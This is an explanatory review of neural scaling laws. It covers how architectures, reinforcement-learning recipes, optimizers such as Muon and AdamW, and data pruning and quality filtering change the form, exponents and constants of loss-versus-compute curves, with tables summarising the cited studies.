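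The grown network's gain over a standard transformer was 1.55x at 10^20 operations and 1.8x at 1.2 × 10^21, and Chen and colleagues project 2.7x at 10^25. These figures imply a scaling exponent about 5% higher than the standard one. A network trained with eight times the largest compute used in the fit matched the predicted curve, but a 5% higher exponent would increase the gain by only about a tenth over that range. The recipe is clearly better at the budgets they tested, but it is still a forecast that the gap will keep widening.

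The scaling law kept its form in a more radical redesign, spiking networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses, loosely imitating neurons. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) fits a curve to results at four compute budgets and predicts a loss of 2.74 at ten times the largest budget. A 2.4-billion-parameter network trained with that much compute reached 2.76.

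### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Reinforcement learning changes the objective as well as the data. To train a reasoning model, developers start with a pretrained language model and have it write several solutions to each problem. A program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Researchers usually track the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

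A pass rate cannot exceed 1, so it cannot follow a rising power law indefinitely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit an S-shaped curve instead. With their symbols changed to avoid confusion with the loss formula, it is

R(C) = R_0 + (R_max − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and R_0 is the starting pass rate. R_max is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and s sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve describes one model on one set of problems, so R_max is not a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

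The formula separates how fast a recipe learns from how good it eventually gets. Suppose two recipes start at a pass rate of 0.30 with s equal to 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.52 and reaches half its gain after 2,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 0.61 and reaches half its gain after 5,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours the first has the higher pass rate, 0.37 compared with 0.35, but after 16,000 the second is ahead, 0.54 compared with 0.50.

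Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing such choices, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model solving math problems. The batch size and the loss function, which converts rewards into updates, both changed the ceiling substantially. The largest single effect they report came from numerical precision. Reinforcement learning typically uses one program to write solutions and another to update the model, and rounding makes the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Calculating the final layer in 32-bit precision reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

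Most other choices, including how training averages the loss over attempts, rescales rewards, orders the problems, and penalizes long answers, mainly changed how fast the model improved. Letting the model write new solutions continuously during training also brought it to nearly the same ceiling much sooner. Model size mattered more than any of these choices. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

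Researchers disagree about which of these choices affect efficiency and which affect the ceiling. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists loss design and numerical precision among those that more directly affect efficiency, but Khatri and colleagues found that both had large effects on the ceiling. The disagreement is hard to settle because a ceiling is visible only once a curve has begun to flatten. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) argues that shorter runs cannot reliably identify the ceiling, and uses a formula without one, in which the pass rate rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in compute.

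That straight line resembles the middle of the S-shaped curve, so data from the middle fit both about equally well. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), both formulas account for more than 99% of the variation in the fitted runs on average. Their predictions were reliable up to about twice the fitted compute for math, and varied more for coding and planning. In the main test by Khatri and colleagues, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000, also twice the fitted compute. Pretraining laws have held in tests over longer ranges, so the evidence for any particular curve in reinforcement learning is weaker.

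Some patterns from pretraining reappear in reinforcement learning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in compute. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, a model's pretraining loss predicts its pass rate after reinforcement learning more closely than its pass rate before. The MLP-Mixer's low test scores are a reason to doubt that this second relation would hold if the architecture changed.

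### Survival of each regularity

In the table, "constants" means the fitted values other than the exponent.

| Regularity | Transition | Form | Exponent | Constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model loss against data | LSTM to recurrent highway network | Survived | Survived, within 1% | Nearly unchanged |
| Language-model loss against data | Gradient descent to Adam | Survived | Nearly unchanged, 0.094 to 0.095 | Changed, about 5% lower error |
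| Translation loss against data | Transformer decoder to LSTM decoder | Survived | One shared value fits | Changed slightly |
| Translation loss against data | Human to machine-made source sentences | Survived | Changed, 0.28 to 0.19 | Changed |
| Language-model loss against compute | LSTM to transformer | Survived | Changed, 0.067 to 0.089 or more | Changed |
| Language-model loss against compute | Old-style to modern transformer | Survived | Nearly unchanged, 0.089 to 0.093 | Changed |
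| Language-model loss against compute | Fixed depth to depth that grows in training | Survived | Probably changed, about 5% higher | Changed |
| Language-model loss against compute | Standard to spiking network | Survived to 10x the fitted compute | Not compared | Not compared |
| Force-field error against compute | Learned to built-in symmetry | Survived | Changed, 0.142 to as much as 0.403 | Changed |
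| Equal growth of network size and data | Learned to built-in symmetry | Survived | Survived, about 0.5 each | Not compared |
| Test scores against pretraining loss | Transformer to MLP-Mixer | Failed | Does not apply | Changed, 86 to 57 on GLUE at equal loss |
| Performance against training compute | Pretraining to reinforcement learning | Changed, to an S-curve or a line in log compute | Not comparable | Depend on the recipe |

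## Optimizers and the rate at which loss falls

An optimizer affects how much compute a network needs to reach a given loss, as well as which solution it learns. According to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar, 2026), the developers of at least two recent open models besides DeepSeek's, Kimi-K2 and GLM-5, used Muon. In most published comparisons, Muon needs less compute than AdamW. A proportional reduction that is the same at every scale would change only the coefficient of the scaling law, while one that grows or shrinks with scale would change the exponent.

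### A speedup that shrinks with model size

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives on language models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. Earlier papers had often claimed a 2x speedup, but many used a weak baseline. Tuning only the learning rate in the widely copied GPT-3 recipe made AdamW almost twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned each optimizer separately, changing one hyperparameter at a time until no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They measured speedup as the compute-equivalent gain over AdamW, counted in tokens.

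The fastest optimizers, including Muon, SOAP and Kron, all multiply the gradient by matrices. Their speedup fell from about 1.4x at 130 million parameters to 1.3x at 300 to 520 million and 1.1x at 1.2 billion. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon's loss would be slightly higher than AdamW's at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter.

If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute rises about 85-fold between the smallest and largest models. The decline in Muon's gain from 1.4x to 1.1x over that range implies that its compute exponent is only about 5% lower than AdamW's. If the trend continues, the gain would be about 0.9x at 7 billion parameters, in line with the fitted prediction.

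The evidence for the decline is weakest at the largest size. Wen and colleagues tuned the models of up to 520 million parameters directly, but extrapolated the settings for 1.2 billion. They ran a full sweep at that size for AdamW and found that the extrapolated settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best, but they didn't run one for Muon. The speedup also grew with the amount of data, and SOAP and Kron overtook Muon at eight times the Chinchilla amount.

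*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) found instead that, in its small models, AdamW narrowed the gap with SOAP and a version of Muon as training got longer. The best optimizer overall was AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower running average of the gradient to AdamW. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between the two studies to batch size. They used at least 400,000 tokens per batch, while the most thoroughly tuned runs in the other study used far fewer.

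### Gains that persist

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspect that poor settings for the larger models explain most of the conflicting results. They point out that with a compute exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change of about 40% in estimated compute. By that measure, the difference between 1.4x and 1.1x is about 1% of the loss, which a poor learning rate could easily cause.

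They worked out how the learning rate should change with network width so that each step alters a layer's output by about the same amount at any width. For Adam, the rate should be inversely proportional to width. For Muon, it depends on the ratio of a layer's output width to its input width, so it stays the same when both grow by the same factor. Applying Adam's rule to Muon makes the steps too small in wide networks. With the correct rules, and with weight decay inversely proportional to width, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all kept a speedup of nearly 1.4x from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With unscaled settings, the speedup quickly vanished as the models grew. This could explain the fall to 1.1x that Wen and colleagues found at 1.2 billion parameters, but not the earlier fall from 1.4x to 1.3x, because Wen and colleagues had tuned the settings directly at those sizes.

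Muon's speedup could also shrink in larger models because of how Muon approximates its update. It applies a polynomial repeatedly, usually five times, to push the update's singular values towards one, but values below about 0.003 stay close to zero. Magakyan and colleagues measured the singular values in models of 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that they fall as models grow, slowly in most layers but almost in inverse proportion to model size in some late ones. At large sizes, five steps would no longer equalize the singular values in those late layers. Magakyan and colleagues did not test whether this reduces the speedup, and developers can avoid the problem with a more accurate approximation, such as DeepSeek-V4's ten-step version.

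*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues, 2026) compared the exponents directly by training mixture-of-experts models over a wide range of compute with AdamW, Muon and a variant called MuonMD. MuonMD fixes the overall size of each weight matrix, as Marin's optimizer does, but also learns a separate multiplier for each row and column. The fitted exponent was about 0.05 for all three optimizers. AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon and 2.01 times as much as MuonMD. The fit leaves out the irreducible loss, so its exponents are lower than γ and comparable only with each other, but their similarity is consistent with a change in the coefficient alone.

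The best candidate for a higher exponent is an optimizer that averages gradients over a window that lengthens during training, whereas AdamW's window has a fixed length. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such optimizer, ADANA. In a simplified model, a growing window speeds up learning, while a fixed one scales no better than plain gradient descent. In transformers of 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, ADANA's gain over AdamW increased with scale to about 1.4x, while Muon's gain shrank. Part of ADANA's gain comes from a weight-decay schedule that also helps AdamW, but its gain over AdamW with that schedule was still above 1.3x. However, the main experiments used small batches of about 65,000 tokens, and Ferbach and colleagues extrapolated the learning rates for the two largest models.

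### Muon in larger runs

In the largest comparison, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained two mixture-of-experts models. They trained one with 30 billion parameters (3 billion active per token) on 3 trillion tokens, and one with 72 billion parameters (8 billion active) on 1 trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW in both, even though its batches for the larger model were twice the size of AdamW's, which would normally be a handicap.

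These results make it unlikely that Muon always loses its advantage at large sizes, but they do not test the prediction for 7 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The NVIDIA models had at least 125 tokens per active parameter, and Wen and colleagues found that extra data favors matrix-based optimizers. The batches contained 25 million tokens or more, and Muon handles large batches better than AdamW does. Khona and colleagues set Muon's learning rate by matching the size of its updates to AdamW's, instead of tuning each optimizer separately. Qiu and colleagues consider this rule incorrect for scaling across widths.

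| Source | Optimizer | Models | Gain over AdamW | Change with scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Matrix-based | 0.13 to 1.2 billion parameters | 1.4x to 1.1x | Shrinks with size, grows with data |
| Qiu and colleagues | Muon, SOAP, Shampoo | 0.19 to 1.4 billion | About 1.4x | Constant with correct scaling |
| Hägele and colleagues | Muon | Mixture-of-experts | 1.55x | Constant |
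| Ferbach and colleagues | ADANA | 0.045 to 2.6 billion | Up to 1.4x | Grows |
| Khona and colleagues | Muon | 30 and 72 billion, mixture-of-experts | Lower loss, gain not measured | Not measured |

### Separate fits and a shared law

One way to compare optimizers' exponents is to fit a separate scaling law to each optimizer. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) tried this with five optimizers in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, a study of over 250 training runs. Their models had 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 30 to 200 tokens per parameter.

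| Optimizer | α (size) | β (data) | E | Implied γ | Fit error (× 10^-5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.49 | 0.38 | 2.11 | 0.21 | 1.30 |
| Muon | 0.40 | 0.27 | 1.90 | 0.16 | 1.14 |
| Scion | 0.34 | 0.24 | 1.80 | 0.14 | 1.22 |
| Shampoo | 0.46 | 0.27 | 2.00 | 0.17 | 1.38 |
| SOAP | 0.44 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.16 | 1.29 |

*Separate fits from Volkova and colleagues, with the compute exponent γ that α and β imply.*

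The fits in the table appear to be unreliable. They give AdamW by far the best compute exponent but also the highest irreducible loss, which ranges from 1.80 to 2.11 across optimizers even though it is supposed to depend on the text, not on the optimizer. The constants can compensate for each other. For a model with 500 million parameters and 50 billion training tokens, the AdamW fit gives a loss of about 2.47, made up of 2.11 for the irreducible loss E, 0.27 for limited size and 0.09 for limited data. The Scion fit gives nearly the same total, 2.45, from 1.80, 0.50 and 0.16. The two fits diverge widely when extrapolated, but runs in this range are not enough to determine which is right. Removing single runs and refitting also changed the constants a great deal. AdamW's coefficient A, for instance, was 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612.

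Volkova and colleagues therefore proposed a law in which all optimizers share the same exponents:

L = A/(ρ_N·N)^α + B/(ρ_D·D)^β + E

They fit A, B, E, α and β to the AdamW runs, then fit only ρ_N and ρ_D for each of the other optimizers. A ρ_D of 2 means the optimizer does as well as AdamW would with twice as many tokens, and ρ_N is the equivalent factor for parameters. An optimizer that trains N parameters on D tokens therefore matches AdamW with ρ_N·N parameters and ρ_D·D tokens. That AdamW run would take ρ_N·ρ_D times as much compute, so the compute-equivalent gain is ρ_N·ρ_D at every scale.

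In all cases ρ_N was close to 1, so the newer optimizers mainly save data. For Muon, ρ_D was 2.08 on OLMo-architecture models and 1.41 on Llama-architecture models, which were trained on a different dataset. These values correspond to compute gains of about 2.0x and 1.4x, ignoring any extra time per step. Differences in the rest of the recipe could therefore explain much of the disagreement in the literature between gains of 1.4x and 2x.

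The shared law assumes equal exponents, so the values of ρ cannot show that the exponents are equal. On the OLMo models, the shared law's error on the fitted runs was about 20 times that of the separate fits. However, when Volkova and colleagues fitted both laws to models below 1 billion parameters and predicted the losses at 1.5 billion, the shared law had less than half the error. This suggests that most of the variation in the separately fitted exponents is noise, although a step from under 1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters is too short to rule out a small real difference. Their theory does not settle whether the exponents are equal. In a simple quadratic problem, accelerated gradient descent has a higher exponent than ordinary gradient descent, but Volkova and colleagues turn this difference into a coefficient by assuming that theoretical losses convert to measured ones differently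 for each optimizer.

### A higher exponent in a simplified model

Ramani and Jain (2026) make the clearest claim that optimizers change the exponent, in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*. They studied random-feature regression, in which a network's first layer is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights. Inputs vary a lot along a few directions and very little along most others, with the variance of direction i proportional to i^-(1+s). Ramani and Jain take s = 1 as typical of language. At that value, the exponent for the fall in loss with network size was 0.118 for gradient descent and 0.314 for the natural gradient, which corrects fully for the unequal variances. The exponent was 0.308 for a simplified stand-in for Muon and 0.163 for one for AdamW.

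Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions with the most variance. In a simplified analysis with s = 1, the share of the error remaining along direction i after 2,000 steps is about (1 − 1.5/i²)^2000. This is almost zero for the 10th direction, 37% for the 55th and 74% for the 100th. A larger network can represent more of the low-variance directions, but gradient descent hardly learns them, so the extra size is mostly wasted. The natural gradient reduces the error at the same rate along every direction. For the Muon stand-in, i replaces i² in the formula, so it learns the 100th direction almost completely.

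However, the experiment gave the two methods different amounts of training. Gradient descent ran for 2,000 steps, while Ramani and Jain calculated the natural-gradient solution directly, which is equivalent to unlimited steps. The problem has a single best solution, which gradient descent would also eventually reach. For the largest network, with 5,000 units, gradient descent's loss after 2,000 steps was still about 86% above the best possible. If this excess grew from zero at 200 units, the smallest size in the fit, it would lower the exponent by 0.19, compared with the measured difference of 0.196. Ramani and Jain accept that unfinished training explains part of the gap in exponents, but this calculation suggests that it explains nearly all of it.

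They reply that a limited budget is the realistic case, and that the Muon stand-in reached 0.308 in the same 2,000 steps. This is a fair defense of the mechanism, since nobody trains a language model to completion. But every network in the experiment was trained for the same number of steps, whereas developers usually train larger language models on more tokens. If the number of steps grew in proportion to network size, the number of directions gradient descent learns would, according to the formula, grow as the square root of the size. Gradient descent would still fall behind, but the measured exponents do not show by how much.

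The comparison with gradient descent is also weak evidence about how Muon compares with AdamW. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) has the same limitation. It reports that loss falls faster with data under Muon than under stochastic gradient descent, both in theory and in a language model of about 100 million parameters, but the language model test does not include AdamW. If Muon had a higher exponent than AdamW, its advantage should grow with model size, but Wen and colleagues found that it shrinks. Ramani and Jain suggest that real networks, which also learn their internal features, may even out the directions on their own as they grow.

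### Equal exponents after tuning

In *Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling*, Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion using another simplified model. A single layer of weights, the student, learns to assign inputs to 128 classes. A fixed layer of the same shape, the teacher, supplies the correct class for each input. Lee and colleagues split the loss into a radial part and a tangential part, based on the overall size and direction of the student's weights. The radial part is the loss the student would have if its weights kept their current size but pointed exactly in the teacher's direction. It falls as the weights grow, because larger weights make the predictions more confident. The tangential part is the remaining loss, which arises because the student's direction is slightly wrong.

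Each part falls as a power of the number of training steps, with exponents α_r for the radial part and α_t for the tangential part. These exponents were 0.35 and 0.33 for stochastic gradient descent, and 0.48 and 0.08 for Adam. Adam increases the size of the weights quickly but corrects their direction slowly. At a fixed learning rate, its loss therefore falls quickly at first and slowly later, so no single exponent describes the curve.

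A higher learning rate makes the weights grow faster, which lowers the radial part. It also adds noise to their direction, which raises the tangential part. With a fixed batch size, a learning rate η and D training examples, the theory gives

radial part ∝ (ηD)^(−1/(3−q))

tangential part ∝ η^(2/(3−q)) · D^(−(1−q)/(3−q))

where q describes how the optimizer rescales its updates as the weights grow, and is 0 for gradient descent. With η fixed, α_r is 1/(3−q) and α_t is (1−q)/(3−q), so 2α_r + α_t = 1 whatever the value of q. An optimizer can speed up one part only by slowing the other.

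The total loss is lowest when the two parts have a fixed ratio, which requires η to fall as D^(−q/3). Then ηD grows as D^((3−q)/3), and raising this to the power −1/(3−q) gives a loss that falls as D^(−1/3). Since q cancels, every optimizer has the same exponent once its learning rate is tuned for each amount of data, although the coefficients still differ.

Lee and colleagues tested seven optimizers, including Muon. All seven satisfied 2α_r + α_t = 1 to within a few percent. The tuned data exponent was within 2.5% of one third for six of them. The seventh, which uses only the sign of each gradient, reached one third only after they also tuned the batch size. Common learning-rate schedules lowered the loss by 30% to 60% but left the exponent almost unchanged, as long as the peak rate stayed within a realistic limit.

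The best learning rate for gradient descent hardly depended on the amount of data, D, but for Adam it fell roughly as D^-0.25. An experimenter who tuned both learning rates on a small dataset and kept them for larger ones would find that Adam's loss falls more slowly with data than gradient descent's, even though the exponents are the same when the learning rates are tuned at each dataset size.

The model leaves out much of what matters in language models. It has one layer and no weight decay. Its size is also fixed, so it cannot show whether optimizers affect the exponent for model size. Lee and colleagues also found that a different distribution of examples near the boundaries between classes would change the model's exponent, though by the same amount for every optimizer. The match with Chinchilla's data exponent (0.28 to 0.37, depending on the fit) is therefore only suggestive.

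### A run that would decide the matter

In language models, the evidence best supports a change in the coefficient, with Muon gaining about 1.4x to 2x over AdamW when both are well tuned. The evidence does not rule out an exponent a few percent lower for Muon, and ADANA's growing gain still needs testing with larger batches.

Ramani and Jain propose training models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters with AdamW and Muon, on ordinary web text and on a version with more even variance. This would test their mechanism, which predicts a smaller advantage for Muon on the modified text. They estimate that all 16 runs together would take 4 × 10^19 operations, but a single 1.3-billion-parameter run at 20 tokens per parameter takes about 2 × 10^20. Existing studies also already disagree at the proposed sizes.

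Training a 7-billion-parameter model with each optimizer, at 20 tokens per parameter, would separate the predictions more clearly. The trend from Wen and colleagues implies a gain of about 0.9x for Muon, while a pure coefficient change would leave the gain at about 1.4x. With a compute exponent of 0.05, the two outcomes differ by about 2% in loss, far more than the uncertainty that should remain after careful tuning. Each run would take about 6 × 10^21 operations, roughly an eighth of the compute in NVIDIA's largest runs. The experimenters would have to sweep the learning rate and weight decay for both optimizers at full size, because extrapolated settings are the main weakness of the existing evidence. They would also need equally well-tuned smaller runs, with the same data and architecture, to see whether the gain changes with scale.

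## Data selection and the rate at which loss falls

The standard scaling law includes the number of training tokens but not their content. Researchers usually fit it to random samples from one source, so its constants depend on both the source and the random sampling. Choosing the data could lower the coefficient, raise the exponent or change the form of the law. The strongest claim, from 2022, is that well-chosen examples can make error fall exponentially instead of as a power law.

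### Why random examples give diminishing returns

Suppose a learner has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1. Each example is a random number in that range, labeled by which side of the threshold it falls on. After 1,000 examples, the threshold must lie between the nearest example below it and the nearest one above, which are about 0.002 apart. The next example helps only if it falls inside this gap, which has about a 0.2% chance of happening. The error after n examples is therefore proportional to 1/n, which is a power law. The two nearest examples would have given the same answer without the other 998.

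Data pruning discards such examples before training. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, calculated how much it could help a perceptron, a very simple network that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total. A teacher perceptron with fixed weights labels random inputs as +1 or −1, and a student perceptron has to learn the teacher's weights from these examples. Pruning takes three steps:

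1. Train a first student, the probe, for a short time.
2. Calculate each example's margin, which is the probe's total for that example multiplied by the correct label. A large margin means the example is easy, and a small one means it lies near the boundary between the two classes or on the wrong side of it.
3. Keep a fraction f of the examples, chosen by margin, and train a new student on them to completion.

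With plenty of data, keeping the hard examples works best. The student can place the boundary roughly from almost any large sample, and only examples close to the boundary help to place it more precisely. With little data, it is better to keep the easy examples. Keeping the hard ones then does worse than random selection, because the student overfits to fine detail before it has the rough direction right.

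Without pruning, the student's error falls as 1/α, where α is the number of training examples per weight. If the fraction of examples kept, f, is fixed, say at the hardest 20%, the error falls exponentially at first but then returns to a power law with the same exponent, so the only lasting benefit is a lower coefficient. The exponential decline continues only if f shrinks as the original dataset grows. Each remaining example then continues to provide about one nat of information, enough to rule out about 63% of the solutions still consistent with the data.

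The horizontal axis of this exponential curve is the number of examples the student trains on, not the number in the original pool. Because f shrinks, the pool must grow much faster than the pruned set. In the threshold problem, halving the error requires a pool twice as large, even though the learner needs only two examples from it. Pruning of this kind mainly saves training compute and does much less to reduce the amount of data that must be collected.

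*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) instead measures the benefit of pruning against the size of the pool, P. The error of a linear classifier trained with squared error on all P examples falls as P^(-1/2). Training it on only the hardest examples, twice as many as there are input dimensions, makes the error fall as P^(-1). With 40 dimensions, that is 80 examples, however large the pool. But Sorscher and colleagues' perceptron also has an exponent of 1 on random data. Pruning here makes up for a loss function poorly suited to classification, and does not beat the best rate available without pruning.

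### Imperfect scores and image experiments

These predictions assume that the score ranks examples correctly. If the probe's weights point 10 degrees away from the teacher's, the examples nearest the probe's boundary are no longer the most informative. With a large pool, keeping less than 24% of the data then brings no benefit, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46%. Once the fraction kept, f, reaches this limit, the power law returns.

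Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on image classifiers. As predicted, keeping hard examples from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, helped when the starting set was large and hurt when it was small. Error also fell faster than a power law over part of the range of dataset sizes on CIFAR-10, on photographs of house numbers and on the much larger ImageNet collection. The range was short because each curve ends at the size of the full dataset.

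The share of data that could be discarded without losing accuracy varied widely. A network already trained on other images matched its full-data accuracy on CIFAR-10 with only 10% of the dataset. On ImageNet, Sorscher and colleagues could discard only about 20% of the images, even with the best scores. Most of the ten scores they compared worked poorly on ImageNet, which its creators had already curated. The exponential curve depends on discarding ever larger shares of the data, so the ImageNet result only weakly supports it at scale.

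Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, object that scores fail when only a small fraction of the data is kept, which is where the theory depends on them. They cite tests in which most score-based methods did worse than random selection when keeping 30% of the data or less. They attribute this to scores excluding whole regions of the data, so that the model minimizes its error on a different distribution from the one it will be used on. Collecting more data does not correct this, because the scores still exclude the same regions.

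Ayed and Hayou show how strict pruning can fail, using a classifier whose labels are partly random. Where 90% of examples are labeled 1, the other 10% are the hardest, because even a perfect model gets them wrong. Strict pruning keeps these exceptions and drops the typical cases. When Ayed and Hayou kept only the hardest 20% of examples, the labels were reversed across much of the input space, and the error stayed high even with a million examples to choose from.

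They also prove that, for a large enough network and a score that uses the labels, pruning never reaches the lowest possible error if it keeps less than a certain fraction of the data, although random selection does. The proof applies when labels are noisy, meaning that some inputs can have either label. In the perceptron theory the teacher's labels are always correct, so the two results are compatible. Text is closer to the noisy case because the hardest tokens are often inherently unpredictable.

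To fix this, Ayed and Hayou use 10% of the budget for examples drawn at random from those the score rejected, and give them more weight. When the budget is 20% of the data, each of them counts 41 times as much as an example the score selected. This removes the lasting error, but Ayed and Hayou do not claim that it always beats random selection or improves the scaling law.

### What quality filters change in language models

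Language model developers select data mainly with quality filters. One common filter is a classifier trained to distinguish a small trusted collection from ordinary web text. Developers use it to score every web document and keep the top few percent. Such a filter could change the exponent, the coefficient, or only the kind of text that the model predicts well. Training losses cannot show which of these happened, because filtered text may be easier to predict.

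There is little sign that filtering the data improves the exponent. Chen and colleagues, whose growing transformer had a slightly higher exponent than a standard one, repeated the comparison on FineWeb, a collection of general web text, and FineWeb-Edu, a version filtered for educational content. The standard transformer's exponent was 0.1113 on FineWeb and 0.1095 on FineWeb-Edu, each with its own irreducible loss. They project that the growing transformer needs 1.5 to 1.6 times as much compute on FineWeb as on FineWeb-Edu to reach the same benchmark scores. One would expect nearly equal exponents if the exponent came from statistics of the language itself, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) argues.

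Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, treat quality as a multiplier on the amount of data. If a tenth of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, a dataset is worth about 64% as many clean examples. They assume the same exponent for clean and noisy data, so their formula's good fit cannot show that the exponents are equal. In translation experiments by Bansal and colleagues, filtering and added noise barely changed the measured exponent, which is better evidence.

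Much of a filter's benefit comes from making the training data more like the tasks used for evaluation. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained over 500 models to compare ways of selecting data. Keeping the top 10% gave an average compute-equivalent gain of 4.7x over no filtering. The gain was 10.4x on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 1.8x on WinoGrande, which tests which noun a pronoun refers to.

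The choice of target also involved a trade-off. Mizrahi and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on text matched to ten standard benchmarks and another on text matched to 39 different ones. The first scored 66.5 on the ten benchmarks and 44.2 on the 39, while the second scored 65.0 and 46.4. Any single figure for a filter's compute-equivalent gain therefore depends on which benchmarks are averaged.

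Filtering does not reliably lower a model's loss on the trusted collection. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025), stricter filtering usually raised scores on ARC-Easy, but loss on the trusted collection typically fell at first and then rose, sometimes above its value with no filter. The classifier ranks documents higher when they are common in the trusted collection and rare on the web, so it selects for only part of that collection.

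Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a test of whether one dataset is better than another. A model trained on the better dataset should predict the worse dataset more accurately than a model trained on the worse one. Text with fewer scrambled documents mostly passed this test against text with more. The filter's rankings showed no such pattern, which suggests the filter changes what a model learns more than how efficiently it learns.

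### Why larger runs need weaker filters

The best filter also depends on compute. Mizrahi and colleagues found that keeping the top 3% of tokens worked best at 10^20 operations, 10% at around 10^22 and 30% at 10^23. The best percentage grew roughly as the fourth root of compute. A strict filter chosen in small experiments would therefore lose its advantage in a large run, as the Evolved Transformer did when Tay and colleagues scaled it up.

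The perceptron theory predicts the opposite, that the fraction kept should shrink as data grows. Margin-based pruning removes examples that repeat what the student has already learned, and a larger pool contains more of them. Quality filters remove text that looks unhelpful, but some of it contains information that a larger model can use.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested training without a filter. They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the tokens. They then trained models repeatedly on each set and measured the loss on three cleaner collections. The unfiltered text did worse than most of the filtered sets for models with 15 million parameters, but for models with 330 million or more it gave a lower loss than all five after enough training.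 Large models even benefited from added documents whose words were in random order, perhaps because related words still appeared together.

Part of this result comes from scarcity. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so the models trained on the same tokens many times. The experiment therefore shows that filtered data runs out sooner than unfiltered data, but it is weaker evidence about which is better per token. Mizrahi and colleagues avoided repetition and still found that larger runs do better with weaker filters, so scarcity cannot be the whole explanation.

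Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the whole archive of 240 trillion tokens would beat using one standard filter, RefinedWeb, at about 10^30 operations, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs. Extending the fourth-root rule from Mizrahi and colleagues until the share of data kept reaches 100% gives about 4 × 10^25 operations, which is less than the largest current runs use. That rule applies to a collection that had already been partly cleaned, and Mizrahi and colleagues warn that it may not hold near 100%. Both studies suggest that filtering should be looser as compute grows, but neither extrapolation is precise enough to show when filtering stops being useful.

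### From pretraining loss to test loss

Because data affects what a model is good at, it also affects how pretraining loss translates into results on other tasks. Suppose both the pretraining loss and the loss on a test fall as power laws in compute, with exponents γ_pre and γ_test. Solving the first law for compute and substituting it into the second gives

L_test = M · (L_pre − E_pre)^κ + E_test, with κ = γ_test/γ_pre

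This is a shifted power law, so called because each loss has its own irreducible part, E_pre or E_test. M is a fitted coefficient. Compute no longer appears in the formula, so a recipe that makes learning twice as efficient on both kinds of text reaches each point on the curve with half the compute but doesn't change the curve.

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to test what shifts the loss curve. They compared Llama and GPT, which are transformers, and Mamba, a state-space model that carries a fixed-size memory through the text instead of looking back at every earlier position. They measured test loss as the model's loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions.

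| Pretraining data | Architecture | Average loss on five text collections | Average loss on test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 (filtered web text) | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 (filtered web text) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |

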